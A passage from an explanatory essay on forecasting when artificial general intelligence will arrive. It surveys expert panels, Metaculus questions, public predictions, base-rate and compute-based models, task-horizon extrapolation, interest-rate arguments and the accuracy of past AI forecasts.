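P(AGI by year t) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by year t, given AGI before 2100)

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
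|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 25% = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 50% = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 75% = 60% |

The unconditional median is the year in which the last column reaches 50%. Because 50% is halfway between the 2050 and 2065 figures, linear interpolation puts the median at about 2057, seven years later than the date in the heading.

These figures are approximate because the institute published the median answer to each question, and the panelist in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. Suppose three panelists give AGI a 50%, 80% and 99% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, they give it a 20%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. If the answers pair up in that order, the panelists' overall chances for 2050 are 10%, 40% and 89%, and the median is also 40%. But if the answers of 50%, 80% and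 99% are paired with 50%, 90% and 20%, the overall chances are 25%, 72% and 20%, and the median is 25%.

The shortcut works well when people who think AGI is likelier this century also expect it sooner. That seems a natural combination of views, so 2057 is probably close to the exact figure. Calculating that figure would require multiplying each panelist's two answers before taking the median.

LEAP's overall median is about 15 years later than the 2042 date AI Impacts obtained for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), even though LEAP's definition is easier to meet in several ways. It excludes physical work, lets the system fail on a tenth of the tasks and allows it to cost more than a person. But it also requires the system to be on sale, beat very good professionals and convince most of a panel. The AI Impacts date also assumes that science continues without disruption, and it comes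 from averaged curves rather than a median of individual answers. These differences make it hasty to conclude that LEAP's members are more sceptical about AI than conference authors are.

The institute has asked for an AGI date only once, so there is no trend yet. The closest substitute is a question about how AI will compare with past technologies by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. In 2026, experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI would reach 9 or 10 by 2040. The panel's medians imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so at least some experts seem to think AI could transform society before it meets the panel's definition of AGI.

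The institute has since published a ninth wave, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and a tenth, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Neither includes a new AGI date. Both report forecasts that depend on how fast AI progresses by 2030. For example, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. The tenth wave closed on 7 July 2026, so the panel's AGI date reflects opinion from several months before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. (By then AI had already reached or passed the panel's expectations on some shorter-term measures.)

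### When a panel's later opinion settles the question

Scoring forecasts of AGI's arrival requires some way of deciding who was right. Bostrom was to decide this in the tournament, while in LEAP the panel decides, and its members predict what their fellow panelists will say at a later date. This method makes it possible to score forecasts about vague events, but it also led to a dispute in late 2025 over what one of LEAP's best-known numbers meant.

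The question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI does years of research in days, writes prize-worthy novels and finds new cures for cancer. The experts predicted on average that 23% of the panel would choose this scenario, and the institute initially published that figure as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through why this matters. Imagine an expert, Priya, who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She also thinks the panel is fallible and a little too ready to call progress rapid. She could reasonably give a different answer to each of these questions:

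- **What is the chance that progress will be rapid?** Priya says 23%.
- **What is the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?** She thinks this is 90% likely if progress really has been rapid and 20% likely if it hasn't. Her answer is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%.
- **What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?** She expects 85% of panelists to choose it if progress has been rapid and 20% if it hasn't. On average she expects 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%.

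The institute asked for the share, but Priya's best answer still depends on how it scores her. If the penalty grows with the square of her error, as it does in LEAP, she should say 35%. If the penalty is the size of the error, she should say 20%, because there is a 77% chance that 20% will be exactly right. Few people would work this out during a long survey, particularly when the question and its scenarios take up three and a half pages. One superforecaster on the panel has said that he gave his own probability by mistake.

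The institute's corrected wording describes the question accurately, but it doesn't show what the respondents meant. If most of them made the same mistake as that superforecaster, the original wording was closer to what they believed.

Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, defended the design because the institute needed a question it could score, and nobody can objectively score "progress was rapid". He also argued that it helps to separate a panelist's prediction from that panelist's quirks. If Bob is certain to say "rapid" whatever happens, the institute learns more by asking what his colleagues will say. titotal accepted the need for scoring but replied that one number can't separate a person's view of progress from their view of the panel. Someone who predicts a 50% chance of a "rapid" verdict may think rapid progress is as likely as not, or may think the panel votes at random. titotal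 suggests asking people directly for their own probability, then adding a question about the panel's vote. This seems right to me, since it adds only one question and keeps the part that can be scored.

Karger also pointed out that each of the report's main findings rests on several pieces of evidence, so the error has little effect on them, and titotal agreed that this one question doesn't discredit the rest. A commenter under titotal's article noted that even the "slow" scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher, and that respondents had no slower option. Respondents who expected less progress than that still had to predict votes for "slow", so the answers can't show how many experts expect very little progress.

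LEAP's AGI question avoids the main error because panelists gave a probability that most of the panel will agree that AGI has arrived, though this still differs from the probability of AGI itself. The detailed definition should keep the two fairly close, although agreement might come a few years late if some panelists are hard to convince. The institute also planned at launch to run LEAP for three years, so there will be no panel to poll in 2050 unless someone revives it.

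### Metaculus and its two AGI questions

Metaculus publishes a running median of its users' forecasts, which makes it the most convenient source for a current estimate of when AGI will arrive. Its two main questions each require a single unified system to pass every test in a specific set. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has easier tests than *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Manifold, another forecasting site, has a copy of the harder question with the same title and rules.

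| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test at the level of the silver Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on sentences with ambiguous pronouns, and a good score on the maths section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam | 90% on average in a broad multiple-choice exam, and at least 75% in every subject |
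| A further skill | Learning *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play | Solving 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Physical work | None | Assembling a complicated model car from its instructions |

Neither question has much to do with employment. A system could pass every test in the right-hand column and still be unable to manage a project for six months, while one that could do most office work might never qualify because it can't build the model car. Someone also has to run the tests, and AI companies have little commercial reason to measure how fast their best models learn a 1984 video game. The forecasts may therefore partly reflect when people expect the tests to be run.

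The medians have moved a long way:

| Date of the forecast | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Around 2020 | | About 2070 |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The 2020 figure comes from Sarma and colleagues, the 2022 figures from Hadshar, and the rest from Metaculus. The median date for the harder question fell by about 38 years before 2025 and has stayed in 2032 since then. The forecast date for the easier question reached its earliest point in this table in August 2025, then rose by 16 months within a year.

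Metaculus users may have become more optimistic about AI in the years ahead, even though their median date for weakly general AI moved later. In August 2025 they gave it a 25% chance of arriving by January 2026, 50% by April 2027 and 75% by June 2030. The question was still open in late July 2026, so they had to discard the probability they had placed on earlier dates, just as Ruth had to discard her 10% when 2030 passed without AGI. Drawing straight lines between the August 2025 estimates puts that discarded probability at about 36%. If the users had learned nothing else, their new median would have been around the middle of 2029. The actual median was August 2028, almost a year earlier.

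(That calculation treats the Metaculus crowd as one consistent person. In reality some users leave and others join, and many don't update on schedule.)

Other forecasters went through a similar cycle. *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), from FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting tools, tracks people who have published at least two dates for the automation of most purely cognitive work. Most of them moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. Several then moved later, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the AI Futures team, which bases its forecasts on a model. Everyone in the collection who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier again. FutureSearch's author expects the next move to be earlier too, but admits that a good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict that. Someone who expects new evidence to make their date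 earlier already has a reason to change it.

### Why distant questions get less care

People who forecast AGI get feedback much more slowly than weather forecasters, who can check a forecast the next day. Metaculus opened its question on weakly general AI in January 2020 and will formally close it on 1 January 2200. One of the site's scores uses a snapshot of everyone's forecast from 20 January 2020, two days after the question opened. Users can still earn points when the question resolves, but someone who thinks AGI is forty years away can expect to wait about forty years to find out whether the effort earned any.

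Cash prizes wouldn't do much to encourage careful forecasts, because $100 payable in 2060 is worth only about $19 today at 5% interest. So people may enter a number once and never return, or copy the existing median because it seems safe. Some don't take the exercise very seriously. In October 2025, one of the most popular "key factors" on the question's page was a joke about an AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna. Votes on these factors don't count towards the forecast, but some of the voters may also be forecasters.

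With more than 1,700 forecasters on each question, random careless errors should mostly cancel out, but a shared bias would remain. People who choose to forecast AI online are probably more impressed by it than the average person, and adding more of them doesn't correct for that.

The tournament and LEAP organisers have tried to work around the problem by rewarding things they can observe sooner, such as persuasive arguments, and by including near-term questions that identify the better forecasters. This helps only if people who forecast well over one year also forecast well over thirty. The superforecasters earned their title on shorter-range questions, and nobody has had time to test them on questions that reach as far ahead as those about AGI.

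The same gap affects forecasts made by AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes specialised AI systems that now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested systems from about a year earlier on conditional questions, they did significantly worse. An AI forecaster could update its AGI date every day, which would keep the forecast from going stale, but it is unknown whether the date would be any better.

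### Dates from well-known people

The AGI dates that reach most people come from interviews and social media posts by famous individuals. The heads of AI companies have tended to give early ones, and the Forecasting Research Institute's launch announcement for LEAP collects several:

- **Elon Musk** of xAI wrote in December 2024 that AI would increasingly likely surpass any single human by the end of 2025. He gave a probability of about 100% that it would exceed all humans combined by 2030.
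- **Dario Amodei** expected, in January 2025, systems better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027.
- **Sam Altman** of OpenAI thought, in the same month, that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.
- **Demis Hassabis** of Google DeepMind suggested in August 2025 that something we could reasonably call AGI might be five to ten years away, and possibly nearer five.

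The best-known sceptics mostly question particular methods or systems rather than predict when AGI will arrive. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. If he is right, AGI could still arrive soon by another route, and he is working on one himself. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión, but he could be right whether AGI is three years away or fifty. He has also been too dismissive at least once. In July 2025 he called a forecast of rapid progress in mathematics by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, "pure fantasy". Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counts Schmidt's forecast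 among the few that were right about mathematics.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was still about a decade away. People often cite this as a sceptical view, but it is at the far end of the range given by Hassabis, who heads a leading laboratory. Two people with nearly the same opinion can sound far apart if one is answering someone who expects AGI next year and the other is answering someone who thinks it will never arrive.

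These statements are less useful than survey answers, mainly because nobody asked follow-up questions. Musk attached a probability to his 2030 date, but Altman's "probably" could mean 55% or 90%. Hassabis's "sort of reasonably call AGI" is vague enough that people could later dispute whether he was right. FutureSearch observes that most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions, and that those who do rarely update them. People can therefore keep citing a date after the forecaster has changed their mind without saying so.

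Speakers also have reasons to choose one date over another. A chief executive raising billions of dollars benefits if investors think AGI is close, and a critic known for scepticism loses face by moving closer to the consensus. Journalists are also more likely to report "AGI by 2027" than "perhaps in the 2050s, perhaps not".

Laboratory heads know things that outsiders don't, such as how their unreleased models perform, so it would be a mistake to ignore them. Todd, who also sits on the LEAP panel, found that their recent predictions of AI progress were only a little too early, and that events they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher and counts only one of five settled public predictions as correct. Both can be right, because a prediction that comes true a year late counts as wrong in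 the Ledger but as nearly right for Todd. Neither is much evidence about AGI dates, because a year's delay in a coding milestone is much easier to measure than a year's delay in AGI.

Inside knowledge may not fully explain the early dates either. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of LEAP forecasts fall far short of the laboratory leaders' warnings, and LEAP's industry members, some of whom work for those leaders, gave forecasts similar to the other panelists'. Only 20 of the industry members came from the five leading companies when LEAP launched, and junior staff may not see everything their bosses see. But if evidence inside the laboratories clearly pointed to AGI within two or three years, their employees' forecasts would probably reflect it at least slightly.

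## Forecasts from models, trends and market prices

Forecasters can also calculate a date for AGI instead of asking people for one. Four well-known calculations give very different results. Tom Davidson's base-rate method gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2100. Ajeya Cotra compared computers with the human brain and estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040. Extrapolations of recent progress suggest that AI could take over software engineering before 2030. Long-term interest rates show no clear sign that investors expect an economic transformation in the next few decades, though economists disagree about whether rates would reflect such an expectation. All four depend on judgement, but it goes into the inputs, which other people can see and change.

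### A base rate from seventy years without AGI

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked what chance of AGI someone should give if they had been in isolation since 1956, when AI research began as a field. In that time, the person has heard only how much effort researchers were putting in and that nobody had built AGI. Davidson defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

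Davidson started from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day so far. For AGI, the rule treats each year as an attempt with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and every failure lowers the estimate of that chance. Laplace's version starts at 50%, which would have given the researchers of 1956 a 91% chance of building AGI within ten years. Davidson replaced the 50% with a much smaller first-year chance, f. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is

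1 / (1/f + n)

His central value for f is 1/300. If 2026 ends without AGI, there will have been 70 failed years, so the chance for 2027 is 1/370, or about 0.27%. To get the chance for the rest of the century, multiply the yearly chances of failure:

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 442/443 = 369/443 ≈ 83%

That leaves about a 17% chance of AGI between 2027 and 2100.

Seventy years of failure have only reduced the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/370, so the answer depends mostly on f:

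| First-year chance, f | Chance in 2027 | Chance from 2027 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 51% |
| 1/100 | 0.59% | 30% |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 17% |
| 1/1000 | 0.09% | 6% |

Davidson chose f by looking at how often comparable developments occur. If inventions as transformative for work as AGI appear less than once a century, f should be below 1/100. If a scientific field has better than a 5% chance of reaching an ambitious goal within 50 years, f should be above about 1/1000. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak, and thinks a reasonable person could choose a value at least three times higher or lower than his.

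His own central estimates, from 2021, are 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Counting attempts by calendar year with f = 1/300 gives 4% by 2036. His estimate is higher because he also counted attempts by researchers' working years and by computing power. Both were growing quickly, so he expected more attempts in the near future than a count of calendar years would give. He combined the three methods and assigned a 10% probability to AGI being impossible. The chance by 2100 ranges from 5% with his lowest settings to 35% with his highest.

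The method's main weakness is that it ignores how close AI already is to AGI. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems then were far from AGI. The same omission probably now makes them too low. The calendar version counts 2026 as one more failed year, just like 1975. That version currently gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2395, and this date moves two years later with every year that passes without AGI.

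A commenter under *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer from the research group Epoch AI, objected that a "first trial" of building AGI isn't a clear enough event to have a probability. Davidson doesn't claim that research consists of independent trials, and he compared his method with one in which AGI requires several steps in sequence. The two methods gave very different yearly probabilities at first, but after a few decades they agreed to within a factor of two, so the objection matters more for estimates about 1960 than for estimates about today.

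The method is most useful for testing very low estimates. Davidson points out that someone who ignores recent progress and gives AGI less than about a 5% chance by 2036 must think that even in 1956 AGI looked likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 forecast uses the one thing Davidson left out, the distance still to go, and measures it in computation. She reasoned that the human brain is an existing example of general intelligence, so the amount of computing it does offers a clue to how much a machine would need. The method has four steps:

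1. Estimate how many computations a human brain performs per second.
2. Use this to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system. There are several possible comparisons, or "anchors". A low one is the computation a brain does while a child grows up, and a very high one is all the computation that animals' nervous systems did over the course of evolution. The answers differ by many powers of ten, so Cotra spread her probability across them.
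3. Project how much computation the best-funded developer will be able to afford each year, given the trends in chip prices and budgets. Better algorithms also help, because they reduce the amount required.
4. For each year, find the probability that the amount required is no greater than the amount affordable.

As a formula, the chance of transformative AI by year t is

F(t) = P(computation required ≤ computation affordable in year t)

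Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI requires between 10²⁶ and 10³⁶ operations, and that each power of ten in this range is equally likely. Developers can afford 10²⁶ operations today, and the number they can afford grows tenfold every four years. Each four-year period then adds 10 percentage points to the probability that they can afford enough, so the median is 20 years away. If growth slows to tenfold every eight years, the median is 40 years away.

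*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) reports that Cotra's original median for the arrival of transformative AI was 2050, with a 10% chance that it would arrive before 2030 and a 20% chance that it would not arrive by 2100. Two years later, in 2022, she moved the median forward to 2040, which shows how sensitive the method is to its inputs.

The weakest assumption is that having enough computation will be sufficient to build AGI. A developer could match the brain's total computation and still not know how to train a system that learns as a child does, which would make the forecast too early. The forecast would be too late if engineers found a method that needed much less computation than evolution did. Trends in chip prices and spending are easier to check, and Sarma and colleagues count them among the inputs that carry predictive information.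 They also want independent institutions to challenge the assumptions of models like Cotra's, as critics already do with climate models, because these models influence expectations and investment.

### Extrapolating the length of tasks

A more recent method extrapolates from what AI systems can already do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to each model. It fits a curve showing how each model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

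METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, gave a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which came out in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released in 2026, reached at least 16 hours, according to METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Recent estimates are closer to four months, including one by the UK AI Security Institute (May 2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

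To extrapolate, work out how many doublings separate the current horizon from the target, then multiply by the doubling time:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. Those doublings would take about 14 months at a four-month doubling time and 24 months at a seven-month doubling time. Counting from March 2026, when METR evaluated Mythos Preview, AI would complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate by about May 2027 or March 2028.

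METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present set of tasks, so nobody can tell whether the trend is continuing until METR has longer tasks. An error in the starting point would matter less. If the true horizon were 32 hours instead of 16, the forecast date would be four to seven months earlier, which is the time one doubling takes.

Even a perfect extrapolation wouldn't give a date for AGI, because nobody knows which time horizon would amount to AGI, or whether any would. The horizon is measured at a 50% success rate, which is too low for most jobs. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, while much of a real job is working out what needs doing and getting other people to agree.

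Choosing a longer target horizon delays the forecast relatively little, because growth is exponential. A ten-year project takes about 20,000 working hours, and on the same trends AI would reach that horizon between 2029 and 2032. Someone who expects AGI much later than that has to doubt that the trends will continue, or that METR's tasks resemble the rest of human work.

### The AI Futures model

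The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, builds the time-horizon trend into a larger simulation. Its model uses growth in computing power, research staff and algorithmic efficiency, and estimates the level of capability at which AI could do all of a company's programming. It then allows AI to speed up further AI research, which a straight extrapolation leaves out. Each forecaster on the team enters a range of values for the uncertain inputs, and the model turns these ranges into a distribution of dates.

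AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the milestone, "Automated Coder", as the point when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In that update, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reported that his colleague Eli Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The update gives a switch to the newer version of METR's data as one reason. The team's medians have moved slightly earlier since then.

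A company could automate its programming while people still run its research, sales and legal work, so these dates are not AGI forecasts, though they are often quoted as such. The team separately forecasts when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is much closer to what most people mean by AGI. Its forecasts are also conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who thinks governments or companies might slow things down, as OpenAI has done with some of its training this year, should expect later dates.

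The team no longer relies on time horizons alone, partly because it is unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would need. Its preferred method uses how much AI speeds up programming. Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes programming at the leading companies about twice as fast, that an Automated Coder would make it about 20 times as fast, and that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from the summer of 2026 gives an arrival date in the spring of 2028.

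It is hard to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo relies partly on surveys of Anthropic employees, who may overestimate how much their company's product helps them. If the present speed-up is only 1.2 times, the same calculation gives 33 months, a year longer.

The forecasters don't fully trust the model either. Brendan Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60% because it seemed too confident. Lifland expects later dates than the model gives, in case it has flaws that nobody has noticed. (By the team's own grading, AI has so far progressed at 70% to 90% of the pace in its scenario *AI 2027*.)

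### What interest rates would show

Investors have a financial reason to get the future right, so some economists look for an AGI forecast in market prices. In an essay first posted in January 2023, Chow and colleagues argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates would already be high. (A real rate is the interest rate after allowing for inflation.)

People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save now, and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Either way there is less money to lend, and borrowers have to pay more for it. Economists summarise this as

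r = ρ + σg

where r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth rate, σ measures how strongly people prefer to keep their spending steady over time, and ρ measures how heavily they discount the future, including the chance that they won't be alive. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

Investors would be uncertain about the date, so the economists also built a model with a chance of transformative AI in each year. In their baseline there was an 85% chance that it would raise growth to 30% a year, and a 15% chance that it would cause human extinction. With no prospect of transformative AI, the model gave a 30-year real rate of 2.8%. These are the increases for different timelines:

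| What investors believe | Rise in the 30-year real rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% chance by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% chance by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% chance by 2043 (based on Cotra's revised forecast) | About 3 |
| 50% chance by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% chance by 2027 | 13.0 |

The real interest rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and real rates in Chow and colleagues' data had never gone above 5%. They concluded that investors were decisively rejecting transformative AI within ten years and didn't seem to think it very likely within 30 to 50.

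The argument is much stronger against confident early forecasts than against moderate ones. A 10% chance by 2043 would raise the rate by half a point, but the actual rate rose by two points during 2022, probably because of inflation, the war in Ukraine and central bank policy. The smaller increase would be hard to detect among such changes.

By March 2026 the US 30-year real rate had reached 2.75%, according to Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Halperin, one of the three economists, called this the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms. He thinks it rules out any strong expectation of 30% growth soon, though he admits that an expectation of 5% would be hard to detect. The rate has risen about 1.15 points since the end of 2022, almost exactly what the model predicts if investors went from ignoring transformative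 AI to giving it a 20% chance by 2043. But the rate alone can't show whether that shift caused the increase. Halperin attributes most of the longer rise since the pandemic to monetary policy, and says that borrowing to build data centres is probably pushing rates up too.

#### Would investors act on a belief in AGI?

Chow and colleagues assume that markets use information well. If interest rates are too low, they argue, anyone who expects AGI soon can bet on a rise, and the US government bond market alone offers about $1 trillion in potential gains. A commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to their essay, objected that no analyst will be paid to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. A bet on extinction pays only if other investors become alarmed while there is still time to spend the winnings. Chow and colleagues reply that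 this matters only if disaster comes so suddenly that the market has no time to react.

The evidence that people save less when they expect to die is indirect, because nobody has data on savings before an extinction. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy, which fits the theory. The evidence on growth is stronger. Chow and colleagues (2023) found that higher real rates predicted faster growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, but their data cover only a few decades and include no growth rates close to 30%.

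#### Could AGI lower interest rates?

Other economists question whether rates would rise at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, if AI leads to treatments that add decades to life, people may want to save more now to afford them later.

The effect on interest rates also depends on who gains from AI. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumed that each household's wealth when AI is invented would determine how much automated labour it controlled. In the baseline version of that model, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%. In a 2026 model by Maresca, rates instead fall even though the economy grows faster, because AI shifts wealth to people who own risky assets such as shares, while the people who buy safe bonds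 expect to be poorer and save more. Chow and colleagues had considered unequal gains in 2023 and thought the effect would be limited, because the newly rich would have the most influence on interest rates and growth of 30% would have to benefit almost everyone.

Recent data favour the sceptics. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied US government bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. In the July 2026 version, they report that long-term yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which Metaculus users moved their forecast date for AGI earlier. Yields didn't change significantly around the other 13.

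Thirty releases is a small sample, and the result is weaker in some tests that use a longer period. But it holds after removing any single release and after controlling for other economic news. So investors seem to react to progress in AI, but in the opposite direction to what Chow and colleagues predicted.

Andrews and Farboodi can't say why yields fell. In a simple version of the standard theory, falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth, or think an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance has become less likely. Neither is an obvious response to a better AI model. Maresca's second model offers one alternative explanation. Another is that the gains from AI go mainly to wealthy people, who save more of their income and put some of it into bonds. A third is that investors expect AI to improve the government's finances, but the cost of insuring against a US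 default barely changed around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

If good news about AI lowers interest rates, low rates are poor evidence that investors expect AGI to arrive late. Chow and colleagues can still argue that the prospect of 30% growth would far outweigh effects of a tenth of a percentage point, so the absence of very high rates remains some evidence that investors don't confidently expect such growth within ten years. But it is very weak evidence about whether they see a 10% or 20% chance of such growth by the 2040s.

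## How accurate past AI forecasts have been

Nobody can yet check whether a 50% chance of AGI by the 2040s was a good forecast, but some older predicted dates for AGI have passed, as have the deadlines for many forecasts of smaller steps, such as AI's scores on exams. Since 2021, both experts and superforecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, while the people who gave the most confident early dates for AGI have been wrong so far. These records suggest giving AGI a somewhat higher chance of arriving in the next 15 years than expert panels do, but moving the median only a few years earlier.

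### Ninety-five public predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 257 predictions about AI that researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered from literature going back to 1950. Ninety-five of these gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the year by which a forecaster thought AI was 50% likely, if given, or the midpoint of a range. This took some guesswork, because "within thirty years" could mean a range with its midpoint 15 years away or a deadline 30 years away.

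Experts' predicted dates commonly differed by fifty years. However, 21 of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" and 13 of the 33 others put AI 16 to 25 years after the date of writing. A cynical explanation is that predictors choose this range because it is close enough to make their work sound important but far enough away that nobody can prove them wrong for most of their careers. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. It failed, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

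Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. That finding rests on a spreadsheet error, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains, and both researchers agree. The column they read as "is this person an expert?" almost certainly recorded how the person had arrived at the prediction. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong later regrouped the predictions by what people actually worked on:

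| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although each is small. The difference doesn't show that AGI researchers know more, because people who think AGI is close are more likely to work on it. People who volunteer a forecast in public also tend to give earlier dates than people who are asked for one. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates and other doubtful entries, compared public statements with surveys of similar people, and found that the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later.

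By 2012, 15 of the predictions had already failed. Their time horizons were spread about the same way as those of the full set, which Armstrong and Sotala took as a sign that recent predictions shared the same flaws. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out a selection effect. Suppose that every year from 1990 to 2011, equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the start of 2012, twelve years' worth of the 10-year predictions would have failed, two years' worth of the 20-year predictions, and none of the 30-year ones. The failed predictions would have much shorter time horizons overall than the full set, even though people had not changed how far ahead they predicted AI. So if the failed predictions have the same spread of horizons as the full set, people probably did change how far ahead they predicted it.

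A direct comparison is more useful. Predictions from before and after 2000 put AI at similar distances, which might mean that people pick a comfortable number of years and ignore the evidence. But it might not, since Davidson's base-rate method also gives a date that recedes as the years pass. The very early public predictions were clearly too optimistic. All six from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away. An early survey of 63 researchers by the computer scientist Donald Michie had a median of 50 years, so the optimists may simply have been the ones who spoke up. (Michie's respondents apparently had no option between 20 and 50 years, so their median is a rough one.)

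### Milestones in the researcher surveys

The task forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys can be checked sooner than the dates for AGI. Three of the 2016 milestones show how mixed the results were by 2023, when Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the forecasts with events:

| Milestone | 50% year given in 2016 | Position in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a good high-school essay | 2026 | Met in 2022 |
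| Fold laundry as well as a shop assistant | About 2022 | Not met |
| Beat the best human players at new levels of *Angry Birds* | 2019 | Not met |

Asterisk concluded that, across all 32 milestones, the experts had got the pace "just right". Levermore (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. The experts' answers implied that AI would have met nine milestones by then, and he judged that it had met ten. Text generation and coding had progressed faster than they expected, and robotics and game playing more slowly.

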